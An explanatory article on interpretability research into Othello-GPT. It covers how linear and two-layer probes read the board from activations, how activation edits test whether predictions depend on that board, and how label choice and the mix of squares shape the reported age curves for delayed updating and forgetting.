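# How sequence models represent and update the state of a world over time

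## World state, probes and the time since a state last changed

A sequence model is a program that takes in an ordered list of items, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and predicts the next one. The list usually describes something that changes. Characters in a story move from room to room, and players in a game add pieces to the board and change the ones already there. The *world state* is the set of facts that hold at a given point in the list, such as which disc lies on each square after move 20 or which drawer the keys are in after the third sentence.

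Researchers have often read the world state from the numbers inside a trained model, even when the training data contained only the list of events. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on records of the board game Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Whether a model represents the state at all is a separate question from how that internal record changes as events arrive. A change might become readable only some time after the event that caused it (*delayed updating*), and a fact that still holds might become harder to read as later events accumulate (*forgetting*).

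### The grid of activations

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants. A transformer turns each input item (a *token*) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is an *activation*, written $x_t^l$. For a game of 59 moves, an 8-layer model therefore produces 472 activations, in a grid of 59 columns and 8 rows.

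Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a position from other positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then reworks the vector at one position without access to the others. Both parts add their output to what was already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. Leaving out a rescaling step,

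$$m_t^l = x_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_t^{l-1}), \qquad x_t^l = m_t^l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_t^l).$$

The attention term stops at position $t$ because these models use a causal mask, which hides later positions from earlier ones. The activations in column $t$ therefore depend only on the first $t$ moves and never change afterwards. When move $t+1$ arrives, the model updates by computing a new column rather than overwriting an old one. Information computed in layer $l$ at position $t$ can reach column $t+1$ only from layer $l+1$ upwards, since attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below.

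During training, a final linear map takes the top activation in each column and gives a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure, called next-token training, does not include a world state.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs occupy the centre squares at the start, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line, in any direction, between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The player then turns over all the discs caught this way. For example, if a row contains black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and the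 row becomes four blacks. White may turn some of them back on the next move. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves.

Every move changes at least two squares, the one it fills and at least one that it flips. A square fills only once but can flip many times. An empty square has never changed, while a filled square may have last changed one move ago or forty moves ago.

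Li and colleagues gave their model each game as a list of the squares on which the players put discs, without the rules or the board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves for training. The model has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (units that run attention in parallel), and activations of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives the total as 25.3 million weights and notes that the model takes in at most 59 moves.

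On games held back from training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot account for this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained the model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A version trained on human championship games had a higher error rate of 5.17%. The name Othello-GPT usually refers to the version trained on random games.

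Predicting legal moves requires the board, or something equivalent, and the board has to be worked out from the moves. A token such as F4 gives only the square where a disc was placed. The disc's colour depends on whose turn it was, and the players do not strictly alternate. When one player passes, the other moves twice in a row, and the record does not mark the pass. Which discs flip depends on the whole board at that moment, and therefore on all the earlier flips. A short program can replay the game and recover the board exactly, so the moves do determine the state, but no single token contains it. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the input, since it only requires checking whether the square's token has appeared yet, but that its colour in general is not. The model is slightly less accurate right after a pass. Garg (2026), in *How High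 Is 0.6?*, ran the released model on 1,000 random games and got a legal prediction at 99.94% of positions overall and at 98.67% of those right after a pass.

Next-token training produces a record of the whole board at every position, even though many squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) attributes this to two indirect effects of training. First, later positions draw on earlier activations through attention, so information that is useless for predicting the next move can still lower the error ten moves later. Second, every position uses the same weights, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at the others. Training also directly favours representing the squares that do affect the next move, and in their own Othello model Rofin and colleagues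 measured a larger combined direct and indirect influence for those squares. How readable a square is may therefore depend on whether it affects the next move, as well as on when it last changed.

### Reading a square with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on many games and collects the activations at one layer. Each activation gets a label, the true state of square C4 for instance. The classifier learns from part of this data and takes its test on the rest. The simplest kind is linear:

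$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_t^l).$$

Here $W$ is a 3×512 table of learned weights that yields one score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. A two-layer probe puts $H$ hidden units in between:

$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x_t^l)).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This nonlinearity lets the probe detect facts that no single weighted sum of the 512 numbers would give, and a larger $H$ gives the probe more capacity. The choice of labels for the three answers also matters a lot. They can be black, white and empty (*absolute labels*) or mine, yours and empty from the point of view of the player about to move (*relative labels*).

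With absolute labels, the linear probes that Li and colleagues trained had error rates of at least 20% at every layer. Their two-layer probes reached an error rate of 1.7% after layer 7, but stayed above 25% on an untrained network of the same shape. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

A figure like 1.7% is good evidence that the state is readable, but there are several ways a state can be readable without the model's own computation depending on it.

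Because the moves determine the board, a probe with enough capacity could compute the board from traces of the moves in the activations, even if the network does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the original Othello result, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, had already noted a related risk, that complex probes infer features the network does not use. The same kind of probe does badly on the untrained network, which receives the same moves, and this partly answers the objection. But training could make the moves easier for a probe to use without the model ever computing a board. Simple features of the input may also be enough to predict much of the answer. Garg calls the accuracy reachable from such features alone, without the computation under test, the *floor*, and argues that a probe score means little until one knows how far it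 is above the floor.

A model may not use a fact even when its activations carry it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of other sentences with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in a puzzle-solving network. Linear probes read facts such as broken Sudoku constraints at about 90%, yet erasing the directions the probes used had about the same effect as erasing random ones. A single probe can pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the features a probe shares with the model flipped the model's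 output substantially more than removing features that only the probe picked up.

An *intervention*, where one is possible, settles whether a model's output depends on what a probe reads, by editing the activations and checking how the output changes. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in the last column until their probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. By that standard, the unedited model made 2.68 errors per case and the edited model made 0.12. The board that the probe reads therefore does affect Othello-GPT's predictions, at least on average over the 1,000 cases tested.

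Low accuracy also calls for caution. Barez and colleagues list it as a misuse of probes to conclude from a poor score that information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read. In studies of delayed updating and forgetting, a dip in accuracy therefore shows that a state has become harder for the probe to read, but further evidence is needed to show that the model has lost it.

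### Two clocks

The grid has one column for each move, in order from left to right, and the model's layers run from bottom to top. The model goes through all of its layers at each move, so "late" can mean either a later move or a higher layer.

Suppose that move 20 turns the disc on D3 from white to black. In one imaginary model, probes in column 20 read white after layers 1 to 3 and black from layer 4 on. The update takes several layers, but it is complete before the model predicts move 21. In a second model, probes read white at every layer of column 20 and black only from column 21 or 22. If this model relies on what the probes read, it predicts move 21 from an outdated board. A probe of column 20 at layer 3 alone would read white in both models.

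The error rate of the two-layer probes falls from 11.3% after layer 1 to 3.4% after layer 4 and 1.7% after layer 7, then rises to 4.6% after layer 8. Each figure averages over all moves, so the figures show how the error changes from layer to layer but not from move to move.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that a transformer has no loop that takes the old board position, applies the latest flips and produces the new position. Updating the board one move at a time would take one layer per move, so a full game would need about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has 8. They also recorded, for each move of the game, the earliest layer at which probes read all 64 squares correctly.

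### Age, and what an average hides

The *age* $k$ of a square's state is the number of moves since the square last changed. A square that the latest move filled or flipped has age 0. If a square has never changed, its age is the number of moves since the start of the game. The *age curve* $a(k)$ is the probe's accuracy on states of age $k$.

*Static probing* reports one accuracy averaged over all moments. *Time-resolved probing* reports accuracy separately by age, by position in the sequence, or by both. The link between them is simple bookkeeping. If $n_k$ of the $n$ test cases have age $k$, and the probe gets $c_k$ of those right, the static accuracy is

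$$A = \sum_k \frac{c_k}{n} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{c_k}{n_k} = \sum_k w(k)\,a(k),$$

where $w(k)$ is the share of cases at age $k$. Here is an invented example with three age groups:

| State of the square | Share of cases | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just changed | 10% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| Middle-aged | 40% | 99% | 39.6 points |
| Old | 50% | 95% | 47.5 points |
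| All | 100% | | 95.1% |

The probe gets one in five just-changed states wrong, which can't be seen from the 95.1% average alone. A probe with 95.1% accuracy at every age would have the same static score, but with no difference between ages, there would be nothing to explain about updating. The average also depends on the share of states at each age. With shares of 30, 40 and 30%, the same three accuracies give 92.1%, so a set of games in which squares change more often would lower the score even if the probe were just as accurate at each age.

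In Othello, a probe's overall accuracy can hide errors on just-changed states even more than in the example. Each move changes at least two of the 64 squares. If every move changed only two, just-changed states would make up about 3% of cases, and a probe that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score 96.9%. Many moves flip more than one disc, so the true share is larger, but most squares stay the same on most moves.

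Splitting by age alone can mislead. Age cannot exceed the number of moves played, so very old states occur only late in a game, when the board is fuller. Squares that have just changed always hold a disc, whereas older ones may be empty. A difference between two ages may therefore come from the stage of the game or from what is on the square, which is a reason to split by move number as well and compare squares with the same contents.

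In a preliminary analysis in an appendix, Li and colleagues sorted the probe's test cases by how many steps a square had been in its current state. For two-layer probes of moderate size, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of steps increased.

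## The view that the model holds a board, updates it late and then forgets

Li and colleagues took that rise and fall to reflect how clearly Othello-GPT represents the board. On their reading, the model keeps an internal copy of the board and predicts legal moves from it. They think a change on the real board takes a while to show up clearly in the copy, and a square that has stayed the same for many moves becomes harder to make out again. There is extensive evidence that the internal board exists and affects predictions, including later work by several other groups. The evidence about timing is limited to one plot in an appendix.

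### The board that probes find

Li and colleagues trained linear and two-layer probes at every layer of three networks: the model trained on random games, the model trained on championship games, and an untrained network with random weights. With absolute labels, the probes got the following percentages of squares wrong:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, random games | Two-layer, untrained | Two-layer, championship | Two-layer, random games |
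|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The low error rates depend on both training and a stronger probe. On the untrained network, replacing the linear probe with a two-layer one lowers the error by at most 2.5 points. Training the network on random games lowers the linear probe's error by at most 7.4 points. Making both changes at layer 7 lowers the error from 28.7% to 1.7%. Chance variation is far too small to matter, since the standard deviations were 0.1 points or less when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The linear probes' 20% error, however, depends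 on the choice of labels, because relative labels make the board much easier to read linearly.

The championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the model trained on random games. Its board is harder to read, and it predicts illegal moves more often, as one would expect if the predictions come from the board. Vafa and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Cao and colleagues, found that the championship model sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. The case for an internal board is therefore strongest for the model trained on random games.

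### Accuracy by age

In the appendix, Li and colleagues ask whether the model updates its board immediately after each move and whether older information fades as new moves arrive. They plot age curves for two-layer probes with different numbers of hidden units.

Probes with more hidden units were generally more accurate. For probes with a moderate number, Li and colleagues describe the age curve as a parabola, with accuracy highest on states that had existed for some time but not too long. They took the lower accuracy on recent changes as evidence of "a period of uncertainty" before the model's board registers a change. They attributed the lower accuracy on old states to forgetting, which they inferred happens when Othello-GPT changes its representation of the board. Their wording suggests interference, in which recording new changes damages older records. But every move in Othello changes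 the board, so the curve can't show whether later changes damage old records or the records simply fade with time.

The text describes the shape of the curve but doesn't give the age at the peak or the size of the drop on either side. The figure has one panel for layers and one for age, but the two sentences of its caption contradict each other about which is which, and only the second matches the main text. The figure also covers all three networks, but the text's description doesn't distinguish between them. That distinction matters because an untrained network has no board to update or forget, so if its curve had the same shape, the shape would have to come from the game or the probe.

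The names of the plots can also mislead. Li and colleagues adapted them from the "what-when-where" plots in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). McGrath and colleagues took AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and probed its network at many points during training for human chess concepts, such as king safety. Their plots show which concept appears, when in training, and where in the network. Li and colleagues replaced one axis with the number of hidden units, and called their two versions "what-how-where" and "what-how-when". In the second version, "when" refers to time within a single game played through a finished model. Li and colleagues describe it as game progression, but they sorted by age. A disc that flipped on move 5 and a disc that flipped on move 50 both have age 0 immediately after flipping,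 although the two boards look very different.

The restriction to moderate probes doesn't necessarily weaken the result. A difference in how easily states can be read should show up most clearly with these probes, because a very narrow probe would do badly at every age and a very wide one might do well at every age.

The overall error rate limits how large the effect can be. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, report that a move in random Othello games flips 2.2 discs on average. With the new disc, about 3.2 of the 64 squares change per move, so just-changed squares make up about 5% of all cases. Suppose that every error of the 1.7% probe after layer 7 fell on one of these squares. The probe would then misread about a third of them:

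$$\frac{0.017}{0.05} = 0.34.$$

So after layer 7, this probe reads at least two thirds of just-changed squares correctly before the next move arrives, which means the internal board cannot usually be a full move behind at that layer. After layer 1, the overall error rate is 11.3%, high enough that the probe could be misreading every just-changed square and some others too. The averages therefore allow a large delay across layers but only a limited one across moves. The same calculation also limits forgetting: if long-unchanged squares made up half of all cases, their error rate after layer 7 could not exceed 3.4%. The parabola came from probes of moderate width, which may have made more errors overall and so could show larger dips.

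### Editing the board

The edits that tie Othello-GPT's predictions to the board in its activations went as follows:

1. They ran the model on part of a game and read the board $B$ from the last column. They then chose a target board $B'$ that differed from $B$ in the colour of one disc.
2. Starting at a chosen layer, they measured how far the probe's output was from $B'$, using the same loss $\mathcal{L}$ (cross-entropy) that they had used to train the probe.
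3. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ to reduce that loss. The size of each adjustment depends on a step size $\alpha$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

4. They put the edited activation back, let the model compute the next layer, and edited the result in the same way. They continued up to layer 8 and then took the model's predictions for the next move.

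To score an edit, they compared the $N$ legal moves on $B'$ with the model's $N$ most probable moves. Each illegal move in the model's list counts as one error, and so does each legal move missing from it. Because both lists have the same length, errors come in pairs.

Edits that started at layer 4 reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12 on boards that legal play can reach. Since an imperfect case has at least two errors, at least 94% of the edited cases had none. In a second set of 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are a harder test because the model cannot have seen them in training, so it has to compute the legal moves from the altered arrangement of discs instead of relying on memorised ones.

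Starting the edits at too low a layer disturbs layers where the board is not yet reliable. If only the top layers are edited, the probe's reading changes, but too few layers remain for the model to compute moves from the new board, so it predicts from the old one.

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda cautioned that gradient descent is a powerful tool that can easily push a model into a state far from its normal operation. Nanda still considered the results very strong evidence that the board influences the model's moves, because the model had to do a non-trivial computation to get from an edited board to the right legal moves. The post also describes a much simpler edit, which reverses one coordinate of the activation after layer 4. This edit worked in most of the first few games Nanda tried, though some needed a different scale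 or layer.

Nanda and colleagues then tested a simple edit systematically. The weights of a linear probe give a direction $d$ in the activations for each possible state of a square. To change a disc from one player's to the other's, they added a multiple of the relevant direction at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha d.$$

Adding a single vector to the activation reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A single vector addition has far less freedom than an optimiser that can move the activation in any direction, so the gradient method's success is unlikely to be an accident of optimisation.

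More recent work has extended these results. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models on several versions of Othello and used the same kind of vector addition. A probe trained on the ordinary game could also steer the model's predictions in a variant with a different flipping rule. Brodjian and colleagues trained their own Othello model and changed one disc after move 20. They scored the affected predictions from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the edited one). Gradient edits raised the score from −0.93 to +0.83. The score was almost the same on boards that a game could reach (+0.84) and boards that no game could (+0.82).

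Brodjian and colleagues also found that the edits sometimes fail when the same architecture is trained on simpler games. In one of these, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and discs never flip. Legal moves still depend on the colours, and probes read the board even better than in ordinary Othello. Yet gradient edits left the score at −0.96, the same as with no edit. A different editing method did work in that game, but only when the researchers fitted it to a single move number. A good probe and a strong optimiser therefore don't guarantee a successful edit. In ordinary Othello, flips make the board a complicated function of the moves, and Brodjian and colleagues suggest that this complexity leads the model to compute the board once and then predict from it.

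Two further tests locate the board in the layers of Brodjian and colleagues' model. In the first, they replaced the whole activation in the last column with a vector computed from the target board alone. When they did this after layer 4 or 5, the model still predicted mostly from the new board, with a best score of +0.81. Replacing the activation at any other layer made the predictions worse than leaving it alone. In the second test, they stopped the upper layers from attending to earlier moves. Cutting off layers 7 and 8 barely affected the predictions, starting the cut at layer 6 harmed them slightly more, and starting it at layer 5 or below clearly harmed them. By about layer 5, then, the model has collected the necessary information from earlier moves, and the remaining layers work from the current column.

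These findings fit the account that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh et al., 2025) presents as the standard one, in which the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. They also suggest that the update usually finishes within the current column, before the model makes its next prediction. However, none of these benchmarks sorts its results by how long ago a square changed. Nanda and colleagues did edit discs that the latest move had flipped, but they did so using a separate direction that marks a flip. An edit that succeeds on an average square does not show whether the model relies on an outdated value for a square that changed one move ago, or on a blurred one for a square that changed forty moves ago.

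### How long an edit lasts

An edit to one layer tends not to persist in later layers. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on C4 after layer 5. The probe read the new colour there but read the original colour again after layer 6. When they repeated the edit at the higher layers, the original colour eventually stopped returning.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain why editing several layers works better than editing one, although editing one still has some effect on the predictions. The edit changes only the last column, so attention in the next layer brings back information about the unaltered game from all the earlier columns. They compare the activations in a column to scratch paper on which several layers gradually write the board and several also use it.

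Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest two possible reasons. Each layer adds to a running sum, so information from lower layers may remain alongside the edit. Or the model may repair itself, with other components compensating for the edit, as researchers have observed in language models.

An edit may also disappear at the next move. Brodjian and colleagues tested this with a transformer that predicts each new frame of Rayworld, a simulated world of two moving discs, from the previous frames. They edited the model's activations to move one disc. On their scale from −1 to +1, the next frame scored +0.61, so the disc had largely moved to its new place. One frame later the score was −0.63, and the disc was mostly back on its old path. The edit lasted only when they also rewrote the earlier frames to agree with it. They did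 not run this test on Othello, but their Othello model has the same architecture and would also return to an unaltered list of moves at the next step.

The model forms a new board in each column, drawing on all the earlier columns, rather than holding one board throughout the game. The edits show that it uses each column's board for the next prediction. For the internal board to lag several moves behind the game, each new column would have to miss the same recent change.

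### Legal moves before the full board

If the model predicts moves from its board, it should compute the board before the predictions. To test this, at every move Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the full board was readable with the first layer where the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. They got predictions from a middle layer by applying the model's final linear map to that layer's output, skipping the layers above.

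Early in the game, the correct board usually appeared at a lower layer than the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes did not find a fully correct board at any layer.

The strictness of the test could explain part of the gap. A probe that reads each square correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 right in only about 53% of positions. The legal moves may depend on far fewer squares. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two easier standards. One required only 58 of the 64 squares (90%) to be correct. The other required only the squares that make the legal moves playable, such as the line of discs that a move would flip and the disc at its far end. Under both standards, the legal moves still often came first in late positions.

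This is the most serious objection to the simple view that the model uses its board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may use shortcuts in the second half of the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. After move 55 in a game without passes, for example, only five squares are empty, and the model already has the list of squares played. A rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours may then be enough to predict legal moves.

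They answered the objection by repeating the vector addition on 1,000 positions from after move 30. The average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, a 94% reduction, compared with 96% in the main test. The board still affects the predictions in the part of the game where the legal moves often appear first.

The reply rules out the model ceasing to use its board late in the game, but does not establish that the board produced the early predictions. Pushing the activations towards a different board at many layers could override a prediction that the model had first reached by a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues accept this possibility and propose that the model contains several circuits for finding legal moves. They also consider a version in which lower layers make a rough prediction and higher layers use the board to refine it. The top prediction was illegal 21.5% of the time after layer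 1, 4.9% after layer 5 and 0.1% after layer 8, which fits gradual refinement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study with others, now accept that Othello-GPT relies on brittle rules of thumb as well as its board, and that the board explains only part of its behaviour.

Evidence about forgetting also comes from the end of the game, where Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate. They could not tell whether the model has less need for a perfect board once shortcuts are enough, or relies on shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board. In a related result, Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but increases with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

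A model that forgot old squares would show both of these declines. But the oldest states all come from late positions, so the age curve will also fall at the oldest ages if late boards are harder to read for some reason other than forgetting.

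## The view that labels and easy guesses explain much of the curve

An age curve depends on the probe and the test cases as well as the model. Li and colleagues trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They saw the rise and fall in probes with a moderate number of hidden units, and they do not mention separating discs from empty squares. Each of these choices could bend the curve even if the model updated its board at every move and forgot nothing.

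### Relative labels make the board linear

Nanda and colleagues probed the same trained model with both sets of labels. Linear probes scored about 75% at nearly every layer with absolute labels and reached 99.6% with relative labels (mine, yours or empty).

A score of 75% is little better than guessing the colour of every disc. After move $t$ the board holds $4+t$ discs. Over moves 1 to 59 that averages 34 discs and 30 empty squares, so about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for each disc would score

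$$0.47 + \frac{0.53}{2} \approx 0.73.$$

By the same count, always answering "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time, so the 47% error rate that Li and colleagues give for this guess in a footnote is actually its accuracy. Recognising empty squares is the easy part. The probes of Nanda and colleagues separated them from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention.

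Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same gap in an 8-layer model that they trained themselves. Their linear probes had these accuracies:

| Layer | Absolute labels | Relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
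| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The linear probe does not improve from layer to layer with absolute labels, but with relative labels most of the remaining errors disappear between layers 1 and 6.

Two studies from 2026 confirm the high score. Cao and colleagues got 99.4% with linear probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg reached 99% with a more constrained probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their probe has one vector for each square, one for each answer and a shared map that combines them. It uses 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. Edits based on this probe also changed the model's predictions as intended.

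Hazineh and colleagues explain that relative labels ("mine" and "yours") suit the task because the model has to predict Black's moves at some positions and White's at others. The rule for a legal move refers only to one's own discs and the opponent's, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so relative labels let one computation serve both players. Consistent with this account, nearly all the attention heads in layers 3 and 4 of their model follow the moves of just one player, either the one about to move or the opponent. Black and white seem the obvious labels to a human observer, and Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions".

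### Why absolute colour is harder to read

Let $b=+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Let $r=+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Let $q=+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. Then

$$b = r\,q.$$

A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer depends on whether two facts agree, so knowing only one of them doesn't help.

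Suppose the activation carries $r$ and $q$ along two separate directions. A linear probe can only add them up, so its score for black over white has the form

$$s = \alpha r + \beta q + \gamma.$$

The score has to be positive when $r$ and $q$ are both $+1$ and when both are $-1$. Adding those two conditions gives $2\gamma>0$. The score has to be negative when $r$ and $q$ differ, and adding those two conditions gives $2\gamma<0$, so no choice of weights works. A linear probe could read absolute colour only if the model had already computed and stored the product of $r$ and $q$, and a score of 75% suggests that the model mostly has not done so.

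A two-layer probe can do the multiplication itself. For values of exactly $\pm1$,

$$r\,q = |r+q|-1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-r-q)-1,$$

so two hidden units are enough to tell black from white in the ideal case. Real activations are less tidy. If the disc's owner comes through with strength $a$ instead of 1, the probe computes $|ar+q|-1$. This equals $a$ when $r$ and $q$ agree and $|a-1|-1$ when they differ. For small $a$ both results are close to zero, and noise decides the answer. For $a$ above 2 both results are positive, and the probe answers "black" every time. A linear probe with relative labels needs only the sign of $ar$, which is correct at any strength.

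A narrow probe with absolute labels could therefore do best at middling strengths. If the signal for a disc's owner grew stronger with age, such a probe's accuracy could rise and then fall even while the model's own record only became clearer. This is only a possibility, because training can widen the range of strengths the probe reads reliably, by giving more weight to $q$ or using more hidden units, and there seems to be no published measurement of how signal strength changes with age. But Li and colleagues saw the rise and fall in probes of moderate width, which are more prone to this problem than wide ones.

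### What counts as a change

The first two moves of a game show how far the two sets of labels can disagree. White starts on D5 and E4, and Black on D4 and E5. Black opens with E3, which flips E4 to black. White replies with F3, which flips E4 back to white because it lies on the diagonal between F3 and D5.

| Square | Start (Black to move) | After E3 (White to move) | After F3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
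| E4 | white, yours | black, yours | white, yours |
| E3 | empty | black, yours | black, mine |

E4 changes colour twice but is "yours" throughout. The disc on E3 never changes colour, yet it goes from "yours" to "mine".

The same holds for every flip. A player flips only the opponent's discs, so a disc is "yours" just before it flips. The turn then passes to the other player, for whom the disc is again "yours". Unflipped discs switch labels because the point of view has changed. Cao and colleagues saw the unflipped discs in their plots swap sides at every move, and note that this comes from the labelling convention and is not a finding about the model.

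If age counted moves since the relative label last changed, nearly every unflipped disc would have age 0. Age therefore has to count moves since the last change on the real board, as in the 2022 curve, whichever labels the probe uses.

Counting age this way has its own consequence for relative labels. Take a disc that last changed $k$ moves ago, in a game without passes. Whoever made that move owns the disc. Immediately afterwards the opponent is about to move, so at $k=0$ the disc is "yours". Each further move hands over the turn and swaps the label:

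$$r = (-1)^{k+1}.$$

Discs of even age are "yours" and discs of odd age are "mine", except for starting discs that have never flipped. Two of the four starting discs are black and two are white, so an unflipped one can have either label at any age.

Apart from these, all the discs in an age group have the same correct answer. A probe biased towards "yours" will therefore do better at ages 0, 2 and 4 than at ages 1, 3 and 5, although nothing in the model's memory alternates in this way. Discs that have just changed differ from discs one move older in label as well as age. A probe could classify every disc of age 0 correctly by learning to label whatever the last move touched as "yours". The information for that rule is available, since Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can identify which squares the latest move flipped, with an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms)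 of up to 97%.

Under absolute labels (black or white), an age group contains both colours only if it combines positions from different move numbers. Again leaving aside passes, a disc is black if its last change came on an odd-numbered move. After move 20, for example, every disc of age 5 last changed on move 15 and is black. If discs are split by both age and move number, the played discs in each group therefore all have the same colour.

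Passes break these patterns, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues describe labels that depend on whether the move number is odd or even. In a game with one pass, that rule would swap "mine" and "yours" on every disc after the pass. Passes tend to come late, when few empty squares remain, so if the test games included them, wrong labels could explain some of the late drop in accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report.

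### Which squares are old

An empty square always has the greatest possible age, because it has not changed since the start of the game. After move 20, the states of age 20 are the 40 empty squares and any of the four starting discs that have never flipped. A disc that a player has placed has an age of at most 19.

At age 0, by contrast, there are no empty squares at all. The easiest class is missing from the group of just-changed states and then appears at age 1. A rough calculation shows how its share grows. One game contributes $60-k$ empty squares of age $k$, all of them at move $k$. It contributes discs of age $k$ from the later moves. Brodjian and colleagues counted 2.2 flips per move in random games, so with an average of 34 discs on the board, each disc has about a 6.5% chance of flipping at each move. About 3.2 discs change per move, and the number of discs of age $k$ in a game is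 roughly

$$3.2\,(59-k)\,(0.935)^k.$$

The third column of the table gives the average move at which those discs occur. The last column is for a hypothetical probe that classifies every empty square correctly and gets 90% of discs right regardless of their age.

| Age | Share of empty squares | Average move for discs | Accuracy of imaginary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 30.5 | 92.5% |
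| 10 | 38% | 35 | 93.8% |
| 20 | 55% | 40 | 95.5% |
| 40 | 83% | 50 | 98.3% |

The curve rises from age 0 even though new and old discs are equally hard for the imaginary probe. We would therefore expect the first half of the 2022 pattern, low accuracy on recent changes, from the mix of squares alone.

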